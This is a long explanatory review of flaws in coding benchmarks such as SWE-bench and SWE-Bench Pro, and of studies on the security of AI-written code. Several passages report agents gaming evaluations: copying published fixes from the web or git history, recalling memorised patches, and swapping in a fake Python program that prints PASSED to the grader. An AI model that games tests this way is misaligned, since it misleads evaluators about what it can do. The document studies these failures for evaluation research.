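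In its slides, the team presents the conversion as something the issue requires, but Bowring never mentions it and says only that the change would simplify the code and make it more reliable. The old code didn't accept a password entered as a number either. It called `replace` on the password, which Python provides for text but not for whole numbers, so a numeric password would have caused an error. Accepting one would therefore have been new behavior, though one could argue that reliable code should do so.

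Omitting the conversion therefore doesn't break anything that used to work, and the issue doesn't require it. Adding `str` is sensible, and a careful reviewer might well request it. But the requirement comes from the reference patch, so the new test is weak evidence that these 25 patches are wrong.

Other rejections are much easier to defend. A patch for Sphinx, a program that builds documentation from code, turned the Python expression `A[()]` into `A[]`, which is invalid Python and therefore wrong regardless of the issue's wording.

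### How many of the rejections are fair

The new tests might reject good patches, so the team inspected them for all 500 tasks. In 53 tasks, it found tests that enforced details of the reference patch. One of these tasks came from pytest, a tool for running tests, which crashed when displaying certain binary values. The developers' fix stopped the crash and also shortened the output to 42 characters. The issue set no limit on length, but a new test failed any patch whose output was longer than that.

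The team revised or removed these tests before calculating its main results. It describes the 53 out of 500 tasks with a problematic test as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues point out that this is a share of tasks, not the share of valid patches that the tests reject. The two can differ because a single bad test can reject many valid patches or none.

Even after the revision, the 53 tasks account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections. With 30 agents, these tasks can have at most 1,590 originally accepted patches, so the revised tests reject at least 32% of them, compared with at most 18% in the other 447 tasks. The original tests for the 53 tasks may have been unusually weak, or the revised tests may still contain details copied from the reference patch. Keeping the original verdicts for those tasks lowers the overall rejection rate from 19.78% to 15.2%. The lower figure still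 includes at least one doubtful case, the numeric password, which the team presents as a real error.

The vote on mutants has a similar gap, because a mutant can differ from the reference patch without being wrong. When people labelled 100 mutants as equivalent or not, the automatic labels matched theirs in 98 cases. But if a mutant of Django's fix left out `str`, people and models could agree that it behaves differently, and the resulting test would still enforce something the issue never asked for.

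Finally, two of the researchers sorted 100 rejected patches by the cause of the failure. The paper gives this result:

| Cause | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 47 |
| Incomplete fix | 35 |
| Wrong type of data, such as a number in place of text | 7 |
| Mishandled boundary case, such as an empty input | 6 |
| Off-by-one error | 1 |
| Other | 4 |

The conference slides by Yu, Cao and colleagues divide the 100 patches slightly differently, with 46 logic errors and 29 incomplete fixes, so the boundaries between categories are partly a matter of judgement. A more serious limitation is that the check had no category for patches that were correct after all, so it can't show how many of the rejections were mistaken. Wang and colleagues did allow for doubt, and they left most of their sample undecided.

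The 19.78% is therefore the share of accepted patches that fail a stricter test suite, and some of those patches may be correct. PatchDiff's 11% counts only patches that are demonstrably wrong. Wu and colleagues recommend measuring how many valid patches a stronger suite accepts as well as how many wrong ones it rejects. For SWE-ABS, that would mean collecting, for each task, several different patches that reviewers had already judged correct, and counting how many fail the new tests.

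## Project maintainers review patches that passed

Researchers who audited SWE-bench patches with new tests often could not decide whether a patch was correct, because the issue did not make clear what the project wanted. A project's maintainers can judge that better than most people, since they decide which changes go in. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (PR stands for pull request). Four maintainers had reviewed AI-written patches for their own projects. METR concluded that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

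### Reviewing the patches as pull requests

Two of the maintainers work on the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The research group Epoch AI had already run all five on the benchmark.

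The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. METR used the other 31, from 27 tasks, to check whether the tests had rejected valid patches. It found only one task where they had, so its main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. This check was small, and METR did not pick the 31 patches at random.

METR uploaded the patches to a private copy of each project on GitHub, set back to the time of the issue, and asked the maintainers to review them as they would any pull request. The automatic checks that usually run on a pull request, such as tests and style checkers, were not available for such old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, because the agents had not been told to write proper ones. For each patch, a maintainer either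 accepted it or requested changes and gave the main reason. The maintainer also estimated how far each patch had got towards being ready to merge, from 0 to 100%.

METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch. This matters because some maintainers distrust code simply because AI wrote it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers' stated reasons for rejecting such code ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". METR concedes that the maintainers in its study could sometimes have guessed the source from the style.

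### Human patches as a baseline

METR mixed the AI patches with 47 reference patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They accepted only 68% of the reference patches, or about 32 of the 47.

METR treats this 68% as the best score to expect from these reviewers, and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, 60 of its patches pass the tests, and the maintainers accept 24 of those. The raw gap between the test pass rate and the acceptance rate is 60 − 24 = 36 percentage points. The normalised acceptance rate is 24% / 0.68, or about 35%. The test pass rate stays at 60%, because all the reference patches pass the tests and so its divisor is 100%. The normalised gap is therefore about 25 percentage points.

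The real figures are close to these. Averaged over the five models, the raw gap was 34.9 points and the normalised gap 24.2.

The two gaps are enough to calculate the averages. Normalising divided the maintainers' acceptance rate by 0.68, which raised it by 47%, or 10.7 points, so the raw rate must have been about 23% of all attempts. The tests accepted about 58%, so the maintainers accepted about 40% of the patches that had passed, compared with 68% of the human-written ones. Dividing 40% by 68% gives an adjusted acceptance rate of about 58% and a refusal rate of about 42%, which METR rounds up to "roughly half".

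The adjustment is uncertain because the baseline comes from only 47 human patches. The true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted refusal rate between about a quarter and a half. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, only about 51% of the patches that passed the tests would be fit to merge, instead of 58%.

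It is also unclear whether the refusals of human patches were mistakes. A project's standards may have risen since it merged them, or the reviewer may be stricter than the colleague who merged them. In that case the normalised figure compares AI patches with human ones and does not remove noise. The comparison would favour the humans, because developers usually revise a pull request after feedback before it is merged, while the models had one attempt. METR warns against reading its results as a contest between humans and models, and says better instructions might fix many of the problems.

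Many rejected patches were nearly ready. The human patches averaged about 90% on the progress scale, and about 85% of them scored at least 80%. When METR counted any patch that scored at least 80% as successful, the raw gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points. By the same arithmetic as before, about 59% of the AI patches that had passed the tests met this threshold.

### Wrong code and badly written code

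The maintainers could reject a patch for three main reasons: it did not properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it was verbose or did not follow the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons mean that a patch is incorrect. METR describes how the share of rejections for each reason changed from one model to the next.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | What the maintainers' verdicts showed |
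|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | The starting point for the comparison |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more acceptances, but also more patches whose main function was wrong |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Few extra acceptances, but more patches whose only fault was poor quality |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mostly an improvement in code quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker code quality than the Claude models |

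Some of these differences barely showed in the test results. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed almost the same number of tasks, though the maintainers objected to GPT-5's code quality more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more tasks than Claude Opus 4, but the maintainers found its code noticeably easier to accept.

Some of the refusals concerned incorrect code. METR called these "a meaningful chunk", according to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. But the maintainers reached these verdicts without the projects' automatic checks, so the evidence for each one is weaker than the failing tests that Wang and colleagues used for their estimate of 11%. The 42% refusal rate also includes working code that the maintainers found badly written, so it is not an estimate of how many patches were wrong.

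An example from FrontierCode, a benchmark by the AI company Cognition, shows what such a refusal can look like. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a task in which the model had to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for error messages. In simplified form, it wrote this:

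```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "The disk is almost full.\n";
std::cerr << "Delete some old files.\n";
```

The user sees the right message because `LOG_WARNING` currently prints to the same channel. If a developer later redirects warnings to a file, the first line will go to the file and the second will still appear on the screen. The patch fails the benchmark, but no test of the program's present behaviour could detect the fault, which would appear only after a later change to the code.

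Maintainers also leave pull requests unmerged for reasons unrelated to the code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), a study of 8,106 bug fixes by AI agents, links refusals to failing tests and incomplete fixes, but also to timing and how a project organises its work. METR's design removed most of these outside reasons because its reviewers only had to decide whether the patch was good enough.

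In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tested the common complaint that AI patches change too much, using 18 recent models on SWE-bench Verified. They undid each block of changed code separately, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On average, about 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in a developer's. The typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation.

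That result depends on the tests, which miss some important behaviour. When Goel and colleagues also counted a block as needed if undoing it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developers' patch, the agents scored 4.5 points worse than the developers. This measure favours the developers because their patch sets the standard. Neither measure covers readability or a project's conventions, so newer models may still have the quality problems that METR's reviewers noticed.

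### An earlier comparison on harder tasks

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compared tests with human review on 18 longer tasks. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The maintainers needed 1.3 hours per task on average. Their changes averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 for the reference patches in the 2026 study.

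Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four included too few tests of their own. Three of the four had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and two had other quality problems. Only one had a fault in its core functionality. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four, about a third of the time the original work took.

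One of the four added a function that cuts a piece out of a text by counting visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes counts as one. The developers' tests covered the function thoroughly, and METR judged it equivalent to the developers' own version. But the model wrote its own code to count the characters, although the library already had a function for that, and added needless input checks. The patch also lacked proper tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

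Four patches is a very small sample. Even if half of all such patches were good enough to merge, a reviewer would reject four in a row about one time in 16. The reviewers also knew that a model had written the code, and they did not maintain the projects. They counted missing tests as a fault, while the maintainers in the 2026 study did not, so the 2026 study's standard was lower in that respect. METR adds that both projects have unusually high standards.

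### How reliable the reviewers are

A maintainer's review, like a test suite, can accept bad code and reject good code. In METR's study, the normalised gap between test results and maintainers' decisions was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so the pytest maintainer may have received worse patches or may have been harder to please, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

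Code reviewers often disagree. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) describes a change to Qt, an application toolkit, to which reviewers gave opposite scores. They argued for five days about whether the change covered enough and never agreed. For *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark of AI code reviewers, three experts sorted 60 review comments into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise. Each pair of experts agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments.

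Reviewers also let faults through. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents and 5,044 by people in the same open-source projects. The odds that a merged change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. Maintainers had accepted all of these changes, so their approval was a less reliable sign of sound code when an agent wrote it. The agents may also have worked on different kinds of task, which could explain some of the difference.

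Some properties of a patch, such as its effect on speed, are very hard to judge by reading. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-examined 30 merged patches in which AI agents had tried to make software faster. Nine of them produced no significant speed-up or made the software slower. A maintainer who reads a plausible description of a speed-up has little reason to doubt it, but timing the program before and after the patch will show whether it is faster.

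Reviewers miss other bugs even though they are visible in the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on bugs that people had found only after merging the change. The best AI reviewer pointed out 64.2% of these bugs in its first five comments. The original reviewers could therefore have caught many of them from the code they were reviewing.

AI reviewers also accept wrong patches. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 Django patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The reviewers could run the code and write tests. The researchers classed 55 patches as wrong, mainly because they failed the stricter SWE-ABS tests. Even at the highest of three effort settings, each model accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches.

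The stricter tests may be partly at fault. For 32 of the 55 patches, the issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. The same doubt applies to Django's numeric password. Shen and colleagues had also rechecked the labels of all 90 patches. Of the 60 that SWE-ABS had rejected, they reclassified eight as correct, seven because the test enforced a detail of the developers' fix and one because the test was broken. They also found errors in three of the 30 patches that had passed both sets of tests.

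Tests and maintainers are therefore most useful together. A test can show what a program does on an input that a maintainer would not think to try, while a maintainer can spot duplicated code, a change in the wrong place or a requirement nobody wrote down.

### Whether the gap is growing

METR also examined whether maintainers' acceptance of AI-written patches was rising more slowly than test pass rates as newer models came out. In its normalised data, the gap between the two widened by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, which METR calls weak evidence. When it kept only models that led the benchmark at their release, the figure fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn the gap narrowed over time.

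*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, goes further and argues from the same data that models had not become better at programming for over a year. The post left out one model at a time, fitted a line to the acceptance rates of the others, and checked how well the line predicted the missing rate. A flat line predicted better than a rising one, with an average squared error of 0.0100 compared with 0.0129.

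The data cannot support that conclusion. With only five points, a flat line can easily predict better than a rising one even when there is a real trend, because the rising line has one more number to estimate and a single odd result can tilt it badly. The five models also differ in maker and size, so they do not form a clean series. And the acceptance rate can stay flat while the code improves, as happened with Claude Opus 4, where patches moved from failing the tests to failing only on quality.

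METR also estimated the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, on which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by maintainers. Tasks in SWE-bench Verified vary little in length, so these estimates rely on extrapolation and are much less certain than the gap in acceptance rates. The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, who co-authored the study, expects even a tenfold gap to close quickly because he thinks AI capabilities double every three to six months.

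No one appears to have repeated the study with 2026 models. METR had listed no follow-up among its *Notes* by mid-November of that year. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, which Cognition released in June. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for it, based on projects they maintain, and defined in advance which faults would stop them from merging a patch. A patch with any such fault scores zero, and other patches earn points for quality.

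Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. In the audit by Ma and colleagues, the same model scored 85.0% on SWE-bench Verified under the original tests. The difference does not measure code quality alone, because the maintainers chose difficult tasks. Language models also grade patches on some of the quality criteria, and Cognition's announcement includes no acceptance rate for human patches to serve as a baseline, as METR's 68% does. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such tools.

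## OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

PatchDiff, SWE-ABS and METR's maintainers mainly checked patches that had passed their tests, but an audit OpenAI published in February 2026 covered tasks that its own model kept failing. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It found that many tests rejected correct patches, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that benchmark too.

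### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. In 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), the tests or the description had flaws that made the task extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

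In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow, requiring details of the code that a working patch did not need. In another 26, they were too wide, checking for functionality the description did not mention. The other seven tasks had a mixture of problems.

The task pylint-4551 has narrow tests. Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable should hold, and gave this example:

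```python
class C(object):
    def __init__(self, a: str = None):
        self.a = a
```

The user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue does not mention the name `get_annotation`. If a model writes an equally good function and calls it `read_type_hint`, the diagram is right, but Python cannot find `get_annotation` and stops with an error before it runs any test in the file. SWE-bench counts tests that did not run as failures, so the patch fails.

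The task sympy-18199 has wide tests. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` is meant to find numbers whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. According to the issue, it missed zero. For example, 17 × 17 leaves no remainder when divided by 17, and neither does 0⁵, so `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0 in its answer. The developers fixed this together with two other issues, and their tests cover all three, but models are given only the issue about zero. OpenAI found that models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

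OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it audited (82 of 138). Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362, which o3 solved reliably. The flaws cause tests to reject correct patches rather than accept incorrect ones, so on their own they make a benchmark score too low.

METR had found much less false rejection, in only one of the 27 tasks it checked. One likely reason is that OpenAI chose tasks a capable model kept failing, where unfair tests should be more common. Another difference is that METR checked whether the tests had rejected particular valid patches, while OpenAI checked whether they would reject a valid patch if someone wrote one.

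### How a remembered fix passes an unfair test

The leading score in September 2026 was 97%, or 485 of the 500 tasks, so that system must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Good guesses may explain some of these passes, since `get_annotation` is a fairly natural name for the function in pylint. But a model may also know the name because the developers' fix was in its training data. The projects in SWE-bench, their fixes and their release notes are all public.

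OpenAI first noticed this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, django-14725, the tests require a new option called `edit_only` that is not explicitly requested in the issue. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added `edit_only` around version 4.1 and decided to include it because hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

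Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six months of progress that led to the audit. Two models with the same programming skill can therefore get noticeably different scores if one has memorized more of the fixes.

To look for memorised tasks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark, for up to 15 turns per task. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the exact change, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment from the changed code. Shown part of one sentence from an issue, GPT-5.2 wrote the condition that the developers had added. OpenAI published examples but did not report how many tasks each model had memorised.

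*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage by showing models each issue a piece at a time, without access to the project's code, and checking whether their answers contained details they had not yet been shown. Every model tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks. The weakest sign was naming the right file or function, which someone who knows Django well could sometimes infer. On more than 18% of tasks, however, the models recalled the patch itself or details of the tests, which are much harder to infer.

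Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming the projects' own files and functions (`QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`), reordering functions and rewriting code near the bug without changing what the code did. The scores of the four models they tested fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. On tasks created after the models' release, the same changes left the scores unchanged, although the agents needed more steps.

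The disguise therefore doesn't seem to make the tasks themselves much harder. But the experiment cannot separate remembering a particular fix from knowing Django well, which is useful in real work.

Anthropic disputes that memory explains its recent gains. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company describes using a Claude-based auditor to estimate how likely each patch was to have come from memory. If the auditor flagged any model's patch for a task, Anthropic removed that task from every model's score. This check should catch long copied passages, but it may miss a patch that depends on a single remembered name such as `edit_only`.

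### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro dates from 2025 and has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each task comes with a list of requirements and a description of any new interfaces, such as the names of functions that other code will call. In principle, these details should prevent problems like the one in pylint.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes how the company checked the benchmark. An automatic filter examined each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts to solve it and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had those tasks reviewed in two ways.

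Investigator agents could read the project's code and run its tests, which helped them tell a real gap in the instructions from one that a programmer could fill by looking at nearby code. A researcher made the final decision on each task, and 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were judged broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

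The company sorted the problems into four kinds. The last column shows the error that each is most likely to cause.

| Flaw | What is wrong | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require implementation details that the instructions do not specify. | False rejection |
| Underspecified prompt | The instructions omit something that the tests require and that a programmer could not reasonably infer. | False rejection |
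| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch can pass. | False acceptance |
| Misleading prompt | The instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. | False rejection |

In February, OpenAI called the first two narrow tests and wide tests. The new name for the second describes the problem as a fault in the instructions rather than the tests, though changing either would remove the mismatch.

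The two reviews differed most over low-coverage tests, which the agents identified as the main problem in 4.1% of all Pro tasks (about 30) and the engineers in 9.4% (about 69). The agents may have been worse at noticing when no test checks part of a feature, since a missing test doesn't produce a failed patch to investigate, as an overly strict test does. OpenAI says only that the agents' labels were more conservative.

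### What a random sample found

An independent auditor examined 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks and posted the results the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. Lenient tests looked much more important in this audit, and the most common problem was tests that barely checked the required feature.

One example came from NodeBB, a program for running online forums. The task was to let people register with an invitation token and no email address. Both relevant tests still supplied an email address, so a patch that still required one could pass. The auditor suspected that the benchmark's creators had collected every change that modified a test file, even if the developers had only adjusted old tests to fit new code.

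In a task from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, the tests required the wrong answer. An operator called `isnotoneof` should return true if a value is missing from a list. The test checked the value 3 against the list `[5, 3.14159, 4]` and expected false, even though 3 is not in the list. The developers had accidentally given the operator the same behaviour as its opposite and written tests to match. They later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark kept the earlier tests, so a patch has to repeat the error to pass.

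The same auditor also called "requirements inflation" the most common issue, apparently meaning the most common fault in the instructions. Many requirements lists described details of the developers' code that the tests never checked. These details could make a task easier by giving away parts of the solution.

The results differ partly because the audits selected tasks differently. A task whose tests accept almost any patch would not have been among the 138 that OpenAI examined in February, because a model like o3 would pass it nearly every time. A task whose tests require a function name that the task description doesn't mention would cause many failures and would very likely be included. OpenAI's first audit was therefore well suited to finding false rejection but could provide almost no evidence of how common false acceptance was.

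The July audit started more broadly because its filter covered every task, and it did find lenient tests. But the filter also used records of failed attempts, which made it more likely to pick out tests that are too strict. A random sample doesn't favour either kind of error, but finding an untested requirement in one shows only that a wrong patch could pass, not that any model has submitted one.

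Studies that start with accepted patches have the opposite bias. SWE-ABS, which also tested accepted patches on Pro, had no way to find correct patches that the original tests had rejected.

Scale AI and Reflection AI later audited the same benchmark in two ways in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). First, a language model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference patch without running anything. This flagged 161 tasks after human review. The team also ran four combinations of model and agent program on every task and had a language model judge whether the agent or the task was at fault for each failure. This flagged 54 tasks, of which 39 were new, so some unfair tests became visible only when an agent wrote a reasonable solution and failed.

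### Repairing the tasks

Dan and colleagues then repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642 in the new version. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the flagged problems. Of the repairs, 223 altered only grading files, for instance to run fewer unrelated tests, so the total of 480 repaired or discarded tasks is not an estimate of how many tasks had produced wrong verdicts.

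Another large group of tasks had missing requirements. Of these, 119 were repaired and 22 discarded. One of the repaired tasks came from vuls, a security scanner. The program had to list the applications on a Mac and, if it could not read an application's name, use the name of its folder. Two agents followed this instruction and reported `Sample.app`. The test expected `Sample`, because the developers' code removed the `.app` ending. The engineers added that detail to the instructions and did not change the test. After repairs like this, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference patch had to use the new instructions to write a solution that passed the tests.

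The team had less success with tests that checked too little. In another flipt task, the tests covered only the error cases of a new cache, a store for results that the program may need again. A cache that never saved or retrieved anything would have passed. The engineers did not write new tests for these tasks, so they discarded 33 and repaired one by adding a single check. Those 34 tasks are 4.7% of the benchmark, close to the 4.1% that OpenAI's agents reported.

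Lenient tests that nobody flagged remain in the repaired version. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write patches meant to pass the tests without solving the task, and it succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from that version.

### Looking up the fix during the test

An agent with internet access can look up a fix instead of remembering it. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an investigation by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor had an AI auditor read the records of 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The auditor could see the task and what the agent did, but not whether the attempt had passed. It concluded that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

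In 57% of all attempts, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost exactly. In 9%, it searched the project's version history, which still contained the later commit (saved change) that fixed the bug. Cursor then removed the history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the benchmark again:

| Model | Open access | Restricted access | Change |
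|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% | −14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | −20.7 points |

Composer is Cursor's own model, so the company had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the problem. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

Opus 4.8 may have been able to solve many of the tasks behind the 63% without looking up the fix. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of its 87.1% score, but the score fell by only 14.1 points when Cursor restricted access. If all the lost passes had relied on retrieval, the model could still solve about three quarters of those tasks. Dan and colleagues saw something similar in a model they do not name. It had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and it still solved 237 of them with GitHub blocked. Some of the remaining passes could still depend on memorized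 solutions.

The amount of copying also varies with the model and the instructions. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, only 32 of 642 attempts by the newer Claude Opus 5 contacted a site that hosts code. Jain notes that agents tried to cheat more often when told to work without stopping.

A copied fix is usually correct code, so accepting it is not false acceptance. But its success is weak evidence that the agent could repair a bug nobody has fixed before.

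Agents can also interfere with grading. The original SWE-Bench Pro grader ran in the same environment the agent had used. Dan and colleagues showed that a script could leave the source code untouched, replace the Python program with one that printed `PASSED`, and receive full marks. Their version of the grader applies the agent's patch to a clean copy of the project before running the tests.

### Where the scores stand

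When SWE-Bench Pro was new in 2025, Scale AI reported scores of 23.3% for GPT-5 and 23.1% for Claude Opus 4.1, while most leading models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. R&D World (2026) collected later results from the AI companies' own documents:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
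| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not listed | 58.6% |

By September, the top score on Verified had reached 97%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI had previously estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors, below the 16.4% implied by OpenAI's audit. It still runs 484 of the tasks, without internet access and with later changes removed from each project's history.

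Scores from different organisations are hard to compare. Anthropic's 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro is nearly 18 points below Cursor's result with open access, but less than four points below Cursor's result with restricted access. The organisations may also have used different effort settings and agent programs.

On the repaired version of Pro, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in October 2026, failing four. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. Scores are higher than on the original benchmark partly because the grading is fairer. For example, every agent in an earlier test failed 18 tasks whose instructions the team later repaired, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of them. The team blocked internet access during these runs, but the developers' fixes are older than the models and may have been in their training data.

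## Security of single functions from Copilot to the models of 2026

The audits of SWE-bench checked whether a patch did what the project needed, but did not try to attack the code. Researchers who do attack AI-written code often use much smaller tasks, such as writing a single function like `last_lines`. With so little code, they can specify both what the function should do and what an attacker must not be able to make it do.

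### Early studies of Copilot and its users

GitHub released Copilot, an assistant that completes code as a programmer types, in June 2021. Within months, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues had tested it on 89 unfinished programs (*Asleep at the Keyboard?*, 2021). They designed each one so that a simple completion could work and still contain a known weakness. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. Copilot did especially badly on path traversal, the flaw in `last_lines`. Its top suggestion was vulnerable in all three path traversal tasks.

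The surrounding code strongly affected how often completions were insecure. In one task, 6 of 25 completions allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. When the researchers added a safe database function to the same file, none of 18 completions had the flaw. When they added an unsafe one, 17 of 18 did.

Pearce and colleagues checked each program only for the weakness they had designed it around and deliberately ignored whether it worked. If Copilot was asked to delete a database record and wrote code that changed the record instead, the program could still count as secure. The 40% therefore describes programs that compile, whether or not they would pass a test suite. A 2023 replication found that the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024).

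In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 33 participants an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and had 14 others work without one. Most of the 47 were students. One of the five tasks resembled `last_lines`. Participants had to write code that would open the file at a given path only if it was inside the folder `/safedir`. Participants with the assistant wrote insecure answers more often on four of the five tasks. They were also more likely to believe that their code was secure.

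Perry and colleagues had two raters judge correctness and security by hand, so their study doesn't show how many of the insecure answers would have passed a functional test suite. Their sample was also small. In an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, people who wrote C code with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs than people without one.

Models can be overconfident too. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, asked three models how likely their own code was to be secure, then attacked the code. All three often overestimated its security.

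### What a static analyser misses

Pearce and colleagues did most of their checking with CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser. A static analyser searches source code for risky patterns without running it. This is fast and works on code that nobody has written tests for, but it depends on recognising how a mistake is written. Suppose a website should send visitors only to pages on example.com:

```python
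if "example.com" in url:
    redirect(url)
```

A URL check that only looks for the text `example.com` is unsafe because the address `https://example.com.attacker.net` also contains that text. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a CodeQL rule that looks for this mistake in checks using `in`, `startswith` or `endswith`, so it can miss the same mistake in a check written with `find`. The paper shows two insecure programs that the rule missed and a secure one that it flagged.

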